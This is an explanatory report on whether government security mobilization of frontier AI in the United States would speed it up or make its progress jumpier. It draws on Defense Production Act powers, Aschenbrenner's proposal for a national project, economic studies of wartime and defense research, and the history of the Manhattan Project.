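# Would state security mobilization speed up frontier AI and make its progress more discontinuous?

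## What would it mean for a state to mobilize AI for its security?

State security mobilization means a government directs money, resources, people or legal powers at a technology because it believes national security depends on it. The United States mobilized its physicists and factories for the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and after the war it put military money into missiles, computers and chips. Since 2024, a former OpenAI researcher, a congressional commission and a growing number of officials have discussed doing the same for artificial intelligence. Some supporters expect a national effort to speed up AI progress, while skeptics expect the state to hinder firms that are already moving quickly. Mobilization might also change the pattern of progress more than its speed, with long quiet periods followed by very large leaps.

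Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They train a model by running a program that adjusts a huge number of numerical settings until the model does well on a mass of text and other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, so a mobilizing government would most obviously want to direct chips and the electricity to run them.

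Private firms pay for nearly all of this. Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, while OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for the year. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4 percent of US output at their peaks, or roughly $100 billion a year in today's economy, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The same article reports that by early 2025 investors had committed about as much per year to Stargate, a single private data center project centered in Texas. A US mobilization in 2026 would be joining an existing boom, whereas in 1942 the government had to create an industry.

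### A ladder of state control

A state can mobilize AI to different degrees. In roughly increasing order of control, it can sign purchasing and research contracts, issue priority orders, require access and testing, control releases, consolidate development into one project, or take ownership. Each step takes more decisions away from the developer. A government can skip steps or take several at once.

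Under a contract, the government is a customer that buys finished products (procurement) or pays for research, and the developer can refuse. Anthropic put its Claude models into classified government systems this way but ruled out their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. The Pentagon objected to those limits early in 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to move up to the next rung.

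A priority order puts the government at the front of the queue. Its legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The original Act included powers to requisition property and to set price and wage ceilings. Congress let those lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, and kept three of the seven titles. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes what the surviving titles allow:

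- Title I lets the president require a company to accept a federal contract and to fill it ahead of other work. He must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without appreciable hardship in the civilian market.
- Title III covers money: loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies that expand production.
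- Title VII holds the definitions and the rules for voluntary agreements with industry, along with a power to gather information.

The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" broadly. The definition, reproduced by the Mercatus Center, includes energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space. Presidents have accordingly used the law for ventilators, fire hoses and baby formula as well as munitions. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, cautions against equating the Act with commandeering and treats it as a general tool for mobilizing industry, including AI.

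The strongest priority order is one with a "DX rating", which marks it as a top national priority. Applied to AI, this rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sells and for computing capacity in private data centers. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that it would not let the government seize either.

The Act has already touched AI. President Biden used Title VII in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order since rescinded. In a February 2026 analysis for Lawfare, Alan Rozenshtein judged that Hegseth was probably threatening Anthropic with Title I, a far stronger power. The Act can also serve as leverage for ends that it does not authorize. Pentagon leaders reportedly weighed invoking it in November 2026 to press Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief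 executive, Jensen Huang, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The law gives the president no say over a private company's personnel, but an official pointed out that it could force Nvidia into less profitable military work. (A Pentagon official denied that any such discussions took place.)

Most of the Act's powers were set to expire on September 30, 2026, but the government was still using it on October 8, when the administration announced up to $150 million of Title III money for refineries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). In April, a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years and limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. Under that bill, a president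 who wanted priority orders for AI chips would in practice have to declare a national emergency first.

Mandatory access and testing would require developers to show the government their models before the public sees them. Developers might have to report large training runs, hand over safety test results or give officials early access to a model. Biden's reporting rules were a partial version of this. In his order of June 2, 2026, President Trump asked companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release, but did not require it.

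Control over release lets officials block a model or decide when it goes out, to whom and on what conditions. A developer can keep using a model that officials hold back, so this level of control may delay public access much more than it delays the frontier.

Consolidation pools the chips and staff of several developers in one project, regardless of formal ownership. Ownership means shares or outright possession, and nationalization means that the state takes ownership or full operating control. In the first week of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, and Trump said that the government might take stakes in them. A small stake without a say in operations would give the government less control than a veto over release, so the top of the ladder is about control, and shares are one way to get it.

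According to the soft nationalization thesis, the United States will gradually gain control over AI developers while leaving them in private hands. A takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, liability, antitrust and the Constitution, and it would separate research teams from companies that have built their products around them. The government can get most of what it wants with less disruption through contracts, access rules and a say over release. The Cairo Review expects Washington to move from visibility to conditional permission and then to classified joint work, and to consider a takeover only if these fail or a crisis occurs. Possible triggers include a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a Chinese breakthrough. The thesis fits events so far, but it is hard to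 refute because almost any official action toward a developer counts as another step toward control.

### Faster, fewer, jumpier

Mobilization could change the pace, concentration and discontinuity of frontier AI development, and any one of these can change without the others. Pace is how much frontier capability improves per year. Concentration is how few organizations can build frontier models. A discontinuity is a single step that brings as much progress as many years at the previous rate.

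Suppose that one score captured the ability of the best model in the world at the end of each year. These numbers are invented:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Faster | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Jumpier | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 56 | 60 |

The faster world gains twice as much each year as the steady one, but no year's gain is out of line with the year before. The jumpier world finishes level with the steady one after six years, so its average pace is the same. But it gains only 4 points a year before gaining 40 in a single year, which is ten years of progress at its previous rate. An observer would call the jumpier effort a failure at year 4 and an extraordinary success at year 5.

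If mobilization moved a country from the steady line to the faster one, the first year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. That would bend the line but fall well short of a discontinuity. The distinction matters because people get some warning in the faster world, while in the jumpier world they suddenly have to handle a score of 56 with laws and safeguards designed for 16.

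Neither implies concentration, since one developer or ten could produce any row of the table. Merging the leading laboratories would raise concentration by definition, but its effect on pace is uncertain. The merged project would have more chips for one training run, which could speed up progress, but no domestic rival, which could reduce the pressure to move quickly.

### Who proposed it, and who is doing it

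Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, did the most to popularize the idea. He published his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, having already founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (Axios, 2024, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that some form of government AI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and does not think the project has to be literal nationalization. The laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. This arrangement would count as consolidation without ownership on the ladder.

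He argues for state involvement mainly because private firms cannot keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and competing startups will cut corners on safety. Speed matters less to his case, though he does want a wartime build-out of chips and power. But he expects the largest acceleration, a decade of advances in a year, to come from AI systems that automate AI research, starting around 2028 or 2029. He hopes that a project with a clear lead could use some of it to solve safety problems, which would mean deliberately going slower. He also does not expect the government to move quickly, recalling that Enrico Fermi waited months for his nuclear research funding and initially got only $6,000.

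*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the espionage argument more forcefully, asserting that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory.

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted for. The commission asked for broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a DX rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Despite the program's name, these are contracts and priority orders,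 the two lowest rungs. The recommendation does not mention merging the laboratories or taking them over.

Hyperdimensional set out the main opposing view that same week. In this view, general-purpose AI is more like electricity or the computer than a bomb, so a single command effort is the wrong model, and the Pentagon may make worse choices than competing firms do. Critics added that the Commission had called for a race without making a case for one, on what The Obsolete Newsletter called "threadbare evidence".

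As of December 2026, the United States has fully reached the contract rung but only half reached the testing rung. Agencies use frontier models in classified work, but the 30-day review remains voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the September 29 order and accord as a choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Officials reached the release rung at least once, when they improvised a temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. They have neither merged the leading developers nor taken one over. China's leading laboratories also remain outside formal state ownership, but Beijing can steer them through model registration, data rules, compute allocation and state purchasing. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that a blunt takeover would damage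 the incentives that keep good engineers at work. These controls put China above the United States on testing and release. China appears to be lower on military contracts, since the same analysis found no evidence that its laboratories were deeply involved in the country's military industry, at a time when Anthropic had engineers working inside the US National Security Agency.

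## Does military research speed up innovation in the wider economy?

Military research funding, one of the weaker forms of government control, has generally raised innovation in the fields that received it, but benefits to the rest of the economy are much harder to find. American research contracts in the Second World War set off a rise in patenting that was still growing 25 years later, yet the country's factories used labor and machinery less efficiently in 1948 than in 1941. These findings can both be true because the patents came from the fields and places that the military funded, while the efficiency figures cover all of manufacturing during a period of severe disruption.

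### The wartime contracts

Before World War II, the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for weapons research, and a year later it became part of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Under Bush, OSRD contracted out most of its work, and by 1945 it had signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in recent dollars. The contracts funded work on radar, penicillin, rockets and electronic computing, and the early uranium research that the Manhattan Project took over. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the share before the war.

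Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, traced what these contracts did to American invention up to 1970. They sorted patents into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT and Harvard ran large radar laboratories. For each cluster they worked out an "OSRD rate", the share of its patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. Then they estimated this equation:

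ln(patents) = βₜ × ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect

The left side is the log of the number of patents a cluster filed in year t. The cluster effect removes permanent differences between clusters, and the year effect removes nationwide booms and slumps. βₜ then shows how far the heavily funded clusters had pulled ahead of the lightly funded ones by year t.

OSRD did not award contracts at random, so the clusters it favored might have pulled ahead anyway. Gross and Sampat respond that the office chose projects for their use in the current war, regardless of their commercial prospects. They also note that before 1940 the favored clusters already filed more patents than the others but were growing no faster.

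Clusters with more OSRD funding grew faster after the war. Those with twice the OSRD rate had 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. That year, the most heavily funded clusters were filing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD money. The gains took years to appear. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war, fell back to their old level when it ended, and had passed ten times that level by 1965.

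Gross and Sampat conclude that OSRD's temporary program had lasting effects because its contracts had brought together enough skilled people and firms to attract more. Firms moved in from other counties and from neighboring technologies, new firms started up, and the clusters came to depend less on their largest patent filer. Patents that cited OSRD inventions explain none of the clusters' growth, and OSRD's own contractors account for little of it. Continued military funding does not seem to explain it either, because the effect was about as large in clusters that received little or no government money after the war.

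Clusters with little OSRD money lost ground after the war, possibly because research moved to the places that got more. If so, comparing places overstates the gain to the country. The clusters that gained were all in counties that already ranked in the top 5 percent for patenting in the 1930s.

To better estimate the national effect, Gross and Sampat compared American patents with British and French ones in each technology. In the quarter of technologies with the most OSRD funding, US patenting had grown over 50 percent more than foreign patenting by 1970. In the least funded technologies, US patenting may even have fallen slightly relative to foreign patenting. The contracts clearly steered American invention toward electronics and communications, but it is less clear how much they increased American invention overall.

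Progress could be abrupt within the funded fields. In a 1946 history of its radar laboratory, MIT claimed that the lab had advanced knowledge in its field by 25 years in five. MIT was not a neutral judge, but Gross and Sampat agree that OSRD suddenly advanced the frontier in most of the technologies it funded. Many of the technologies it delivered had seemed impossible before the war or had lacked a commercial backer.

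### The space race

Apollo looks much less impressive when judged by its effects outside the space program. NASA received over 0.7 percent of US output in the mid-1960s, and more than 400,000 people worked on Apollo at its peak. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied whether the program made American manufacturing grow.

NASA hired firms that were already good at space technology, and those firms might have grown without it. To account for this, the researchers used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space program to list the technologies that a space race demanded. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to find which industries in which counties had a head start before NASA existed. Then they compared growth there with growth elsewhere, before and after the race began.

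Contractors often gained 35 to 50 percent in employment and capital investment, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches. But other industries in the same counties gained little, as did neighboring regions. Economists would say there were few spillovers, meaning benefits to firms, industries or countries that had not paid for the research. Each federal dollar raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with the 60 to 80 cents usually associated with government spending.

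The 30-cent figure is somewhat doubtful, since Kantor and Whalley's 2023 working paper put it at $1.60. Both versions of the paper found no broad productivity gains around the contractors, though. The data also leave out benefits to other countries and to industries other than manufacturing, as well as work by universities and NASA's own research centers, so the true spillovers could be larger.

Kantor and Whalley argue that the space program mostly combined and accelerated existing technology. This may be why it had a smaller lasting effect than OSRD, which paid for the first serious work in several fields. The comparison is rough, though, because Kantor and Whalley measured factory output, while the OSRD estimates count patents, which can rise for years before factory output does.

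### Does public money replace private money?

Both of those episodes were exceptional. For ordinary defense budgets, the best evidence comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025). The paper uses data on 26 industries in 26 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009, and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. It examines whether government research money leads firms to spend more of their own money on research (crowding in) or less (crowding out).

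Military research could speed up or slow down innovation in the wider economy. A government contract can pay for a laboratory that the firm then uses for its own projects, and the firm's scientists may learn things they can use in other work. A contract can also help a firm that struggles to borrow, and the results may help other firms in the industry. But if a country has a limited number of aerospace engineers, each one the government hires is one fewer for private projects.

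A simple correlation cannot settle the matter because governments choose which industries to help. If they tend to prop up struggling ones, public money will go together with weak private research even where it does some good. Moretti and his co-authors therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts public research money for reasons unrelated to how the industry is doing. Theirs is predicted defense research:

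predicted defense research = the industry's usual share of defense research × the country's total defense research that year

Wars, elections and terrorist attacks change a country's total military research spending. In the United States, it fell after the Cold War, then rose from 0.45 percent of GDP in 2001 to 0.59 percent in 2008. The formula divides each country's total among industries using shares from American and French data, weighted by how closely the country's mix of patents resembles theirs. This mostly excludes the effect of a government favoring one of its own industries. When the total jumps, the formula predicts a large increase for aerospace and almost none for textiles. If private research then rises more in aerospace than in textiles, the extra public money is a likely cause.

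Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019, working paper) estimate that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research in an industry leads firms there to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research. Their preferred elasticity, the percentage change in private research for each 1 percent change in public research, is 0.518. The standard error is 0.204, so the data are consistent with anything from about 0.1 to 0.9. The estimate for individual French firms is much lower, at 0.119, and only marginally distinguishable from zero. Part of the gap may come from firms that benefit from a rival's grant, an effect that is included in the industry estimate but not in the firm estimate.

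One objection is that firms might have raised their research only because they expected more sales. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, an aircraft maker could have foreseen orders for military planes. To check this, Moretti and colleagues replaced military research spending with other kinds of military spending, such as weapons purchases and the wage bill. Neither predicted private research, which weakens the objection but does not fully rule it out.

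The effect crossed borders too. When one government spent more on research in the chemical industry, for instance, chemical firms in similar countries also increased their own research. The size of this spillover depends heavily on the definition of "similar". The elasticity is 0.15 if it means similar income per person and 0.91 if it means similar patents. Some of the money a government spends to outrun a rival may therefore spur on foreign firms. But the sample does not include China, and classified work would presumably spill over less than the average research contract.

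The eventual gain in productivity was small. US defense research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004. Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added 0.005 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used to make it).

But *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) found no significant effect of defense research on productivity. The study examined every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five major federal agencies, and it estimates that nondefense research returned 140 to 210 percent. ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, relays the economists' explanation that the public often has to wait for innovations from defense research. The Pentagon also spends far more on developing weapons than on fundamental research. Gains from secret work might take longer to appear than the 15 years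 the study covers, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Federal R&D funding boosts productivity for the whole economy*.

Some of the extra money raises scientists' wages instead of buying more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries, and it takes years to train more scientists. When the US government spent more on research, scientists' wages rose significantly, above all for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others close to defense. Firms without federal money then had to pay more for the same people, so public funding crowded out some of their research. Goolsbee calculated that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

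If that correction applied to Moretti and colleagues' result, a 6 percent rise in private spending would amount to only 4 to 4.6 percent more research. It may not apply, because in their OECD data public money went with large increases in the number of research workers and smaller increases in pay, which suggests that researchers moved in from other industries or countries. But these figures are only correlations, because the instrument was too weak to give precise estimates for jobs and wages. Researchers can also move in from other industries only if those industries can spare them, and by the autumn of 1941 OSRD's research had already involved 78 percent of America's top physicists.

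### Falling productivity in wartime factories

Total factor productivity in US manufacturing fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023). From 1941 to 1945 it fell by 5.1 percent a year, which would leave it nearly a fifth lower by the end of the war. The American war economy is known for shipyards and aircraft plants that learned to build faster every month, but Alexander Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, thinks manufacturing as a whole did not follow that pattern.

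The calculation is a standard one:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labor growth − 0.3 × capital growth

Manufacturing capital, including government-built plants, grew by 6.75 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. Given capital's weight among the inputs, output had to grow by about 2 percent a year to match this increase. But output per hour of work hardly rose. Productivity had grown by 3.05 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, a period that includes the Great Depression.

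Field chose 1941 and 1948 because he counts both as peacetime years. Barely 5 percent of American defense spending between 1940 and the end of the war came before the attack on Pearl Harbor. This choice lets him largely avoid having to value weapons, which made up about 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944 and had no ordinary market price.

*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) uses two bombers to show why wartime output is hard to measure. The B-29 cost about three times as much as its predecessor, the B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen. If it was worth only two, prices had risen by half, and the true output of bombers was smaller than it looked. Wartime statisticians had no good way to tell how much more a B-29 was worth, so they assumed that weapons prices were flat. Field accepts that his year-by-year figures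 for the war are less certain than his comparison of 1941 with 1948.

He blames the fall mainly on the sudden, temporary change in what the country made. Factories had to retool for unfamiliar products, they hoarded materials once shortages set in, and production stopped and started. Japan and Germany also sharply cut supplies of natural rubber and of oil for refineries in the Northeast. Workers did learn to make tanks and planes more cheaply, but most of what they learned applied only to products the country soon stopped making.

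A 2025 symposium on Field's book mostly supported his argument. Mitch (2025), in *Comments on Alexander Field*, found Field's main challenge to the idea of an economic miracle quite convincing, and Vincent Geloso offered supporting data from Canada. Peter Meyer raised the possibility that the new wartime workforce, with more women, teenagers and older workers, was less skilled and experienced, which would explain part of the productivity decline. Field replied that the switch to new products had made much of the old experience worthless. Robert Gordon, who has long studied American productivity, remains unconvinced by the book.

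Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, accepted the decline but suggested that victory had made engineers more confident and managers more willing to fund them. His evidence includes his father, a rubber chemist, who averaged 0.5 successful patent applications a year during the war and 1.8 from 1946 to 1960. None of the later patents seemed to build on a particular wartime lesson, and Rockoff attributed most of the increase to the growth of his father's company. Field replied that confidence is hard to measure and that too much of it may have contributed to the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam.

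### How both can hold

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) at first appears to contradict Field. It studies American aircraft plants during the war, using monthly reports of how many hours of work went into the latest plane of each model. The military tended to give orders to plants that it expected to deliver, so a plant with many orders might already have been improving. Ilzetzki got around this by using the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. If strategy called for more bombers and fewer fighters, every bomber plant faced more demand, regardless of how well it was run.

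A plant's productivity rose by about a third of a percent for each extra 1 percent of demand. Plants that were already using more of their capacity at the start of the war had productivity gains 60 to 100 percent larger than the others in the year after a rise in demand. They moved about 10 percent of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months, and they seem to have been more likely to switch from building almost by hand to using assembly lines.

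Ilzetzki's result is compatible with Field's because Ilzetzki measured the improvement on each model, while Field measured the sector across all the switches between models. A plant could get better at building the B-24 every month, then start again from a low level when it switched to the B-29. Ilzetzki and Field disagree more directly about what happened after the war. Ilzetzki found that plants with a large wartime output patented more in the following decade if they had been working near capacity, whereas Field sees little lasting benefit.

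Much of the apparent conflict with Gross and Sampat comes from timing. Patenting in their clusters took off in the 1950s, after Field's period ends in 1948. They also studied something much smaller than the war economy. OSRD spent $9 billion in recent dollars over five years, whereas Ilzetzki reports that government consumption and investment reached 44 percent of GDP in 1945. A research program of OSRD's size could transform electronics while converting car factories to tank production dragged down manufacturing. So for AI, it matters a great deal whether mobilization means funding research or redirecting industry.

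### Applying the estimate to AI

Moretti and colleagues' figure could be misleading if applied directly to AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that private developers spend $100 billion a year on AI research and the government spends $1 billion. A 10 percent increase in public money would cost $100 million. At an elasticity of 0.518, it would bring in about $5.2 billion of private money, or $52 for every public dollar.

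The problem is that an elasticity deals in percentages, so its value in dollars depends on how much private money there already is:

extra private dollars per public dollar = 0.518 × (private research ÷ public research)

| | Private research per public dollar | Extra private research per extra public dollar |
|---|---|---|
| US aerospace, 2002 | $1.24 | $0.64 |
| Average in the OECD data | about $12 | about $6 |
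| AI, with invented figures | $100 | about $52 |

The aerospace row is believable, but the last row is not, and the formula's predictions become even less plausible for a larger program. If the government raised its spending from $1 billion to $100 billion, roughly Manhattan Project scale, the formula predicts that private research would grow almost elevenfold, to about $1.1 trillion a year, or some 4 percent of US output. If the government cut its spending to nearly nothing, the formula predicts that private AI research would also fall to nearly nothing.

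Moretti and colleagues did not test anything like this. Government's share of business research in their data ranged from under 2 percent in Switzerland and Japan to over 15 percent in the United States and parts of Eastern Europe, so a share of 1 percent is at or beyond the low end of that range. The budget changes behind their estimate were also far smaller than a hundredfold increase. Even the American increase after 2001 was under a third, measured against GDP.

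The reasons for crowding in also look weaker for the leading AI developers. They have already built their laboratories and raised enormous sums from investors, so a grant is unlikely to fund many projects they could not otherwise afford. Smaller firms and university teams might gain more. Public research could still produce results that all developers can use, but a security program would probably classify many of the most useful ones.

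Using dollars instead of percentages gives a more cautious guess. If AI behaved like aerospace, a new $10 billion program would draw in about $6 billion of private money, adding 6 percent to the $100 billion. Applying the same elasticity to that program gives almost $250 billion. Neither estimate is well supported, because aerospace firms sell far more to the government than AI developers do.

Goolsbee's point about wages may matter more here than any elasticity. A government that entered the market for frontier AI would compete with private developers for researchers and chips, and could raise wages and chip prices long before it increased the amount of research. Ilzetzki's aircraft plants offer a more hopeful comparison, since developers short of chips might respond to pressure by finding ways to train with fewer of them. But those plants built the same plane repeatedly, while a developer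 trains only a few frontier models and so may have fewer chances to learn from repetition.

Public and private money would be harder to tell apart in a merged national project of the kind Aschenbrenner expects. Much of the apparent increase in government research would be the same people doing similar work for a new employer.

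## How did the atomic bomb, missile and space programs move so fast?

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI usually mean a crash program, a time-limited effort that spends heavily to save time. The United States ran several between the 1940s and the 1960s. The Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb 34 months after an Army engineer took charge of it, the Atlas program put an intercontinental missile into service in about five years, and Apollo landed people on the Moon in just over eight years. These programs worked under conditions that frontier AI only partly shares.

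### The atomic bomb

The American effort started slowly. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei split, and Albert Einstein's warning about "extremely powerful bombs" reached President Roosevelt in October 1939. For the next two years the government paid only for modest university research, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history. In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences expected no bomb before 1945. Two months later a British committee code-named MAUD estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. The British report persuaded Vannevar Bush, the head of OSRD, and helped him persuade the president. Its timeline was too optimistic, since the first test came four years later.

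A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and has the same chemistry as the rest, so engineers had to separate it by its slightly lower weight. Plutonium barely exists in nature, and making it required nuclear reactors, which nobody had built yet.

By May 1942 OSRD had five possible routes to the material for a bomb. Three enriched uranium, using centrifuges, electromagnets or diffusion of a gas through a porous barrier, and two made plutonium in different kinds of reactor. The program's leaders proposed pilot plants for all five before any route had proved itself (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). James Conant, Bush's deputy, argued at the time that all five looked equally promising but some would probably be delayed by six months or a year, so anyone who dropped a method early might be backing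 "the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

Simple arithmetic supports Conant up to a point. If each route has a chance p of working in time, and the routes succeed or fail independently, then with n routes:

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each route has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75 percent with two routes, 88 percent with three, 94 percent with four and 97 percent with five. Each additional route adds half as much as the one before. Economists at the RAND Corporation, who studied weapons development for the Air Force in the 1950s, also concluded that the benefit of adding routes falls quickly beyond three or four. The chances of success are lower than these figures if the routes could all fail for the same reason.

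The Army put Leslie Groves, who had supervised the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project on September 17, 1942. Within two days he had moved to acquire the Tennessee site for the enrichment plants and had secured a higher priority for materials, according to the Nuclear Museum. A Department of Energy account says he got the highest rating, AAA, by writing the letter himself and threatening to go to the president if the reluctant head of the War Production Board refused to sign it. To avoid attracting attention, the project kept its general rating level with other war construction and used AAA only when managers could justify it, according to the official Manhattan District History's *General Priorities Program*.

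Groves also stopped doing things in order. By November 1942 the project's leaders had decided to go straight from laboratory research to full-scale factories. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did not produce the first controlled chain reaction until December 2, and its small reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. When Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, they said to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer told to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests, but went ahead with the plants anyway.

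Manhattan Project spending rose from $16 million in 1942 to $939 million in 1944, and employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Because 17 to 20 percent of construction workers left each month, many more people worked on the project in total. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates about half a million by the end of the war, or one American in 250.

The plan nearly failed in 1944. By spring, neither of the two enrichment methods still in use was producing good enough uranium. Then plutonium from a reactor turned out to split spontaneously at five times the rate of earlier samples. A plutonium bomb using the simple "gun" design, which fires one piece of material into another, would therefore have fizzled. Los Alamos, the bomb design laboratory, had no finished design that could use plutonium, and it lacked the uranium that the gun design needed.

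J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganized it in two weeks around implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides. A small group had been working on this method as a backup. Oppenheimer also suggested using thermal diffusion, an enrichment method that government planners had dismissed in 1940, to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the thermal diffusion plant, and by spring 1945 three enrichment methods that had started as rivals were working in sequence. Lenfle concludes that managers of such projects should be ready to combine competing approaches and add new ones midway, because simply racing them against each other had led to a dead end.

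The United States successfully tested the implosion bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki about three weeks later. Even then, the factories' supply of enriched uranium and plutonium determined when the bombings took place (Wellerstein 2025, *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*).

### The price of speed

An early estimate put the cost of the atomic bomb program at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Actual spending in those years was about $1.3 billion, nearly nine times as much. By the end of 1946 the total had reached $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars.

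The routes that failed outright account for little of this. OSRD dropped the centrifuge by the spring of 1943 and the heavy-water reactor soon afterward. The project kept some heavy-water plants as insurance, which cost $27 million according to Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). Thermal diffusion, added late, cost $16 million.

The expensive duplication was in uranium enrichment, where the gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants each cost around half a billion dollars. The electromagnetic plant did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb. But gaseous diffusion soon proved cheaper, and nearly all the electromagnetic separators had stopped running by the end of 1946. So about a quarter of the project's budget went to a plant the country needed for less than three years.

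Pursuing several routes can also discourage private investment. OSRD supported two ways of making penicillin, growing it from mold and synthesizing it chemically. Gross and Sampat report an allegation that drug firms were slow to build plants for growing it because successful synthesis could make those plants worthless. Private AI developers might similarly hesitate to invest if they expected a national project to overtake them.

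### The rival bombs

Britain had the best plan for a bomb in 1941 but could not spare the resources to carry it out while fighting for survival. It accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, almost six years after deciding to build one.

German scientists discovered fission and began military research early, but their government never settled on a coherent strategy. Gosling judges that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Wellerstein thinks this was mainly because Germany never moved from laboratory work to industrial production, and less because of any gaps in its physicists' understanding. The Allies did not learn how far behind Germany was until 1944, so fear of a German bomb drove the most intense years of the American program even though there was hardly a race.

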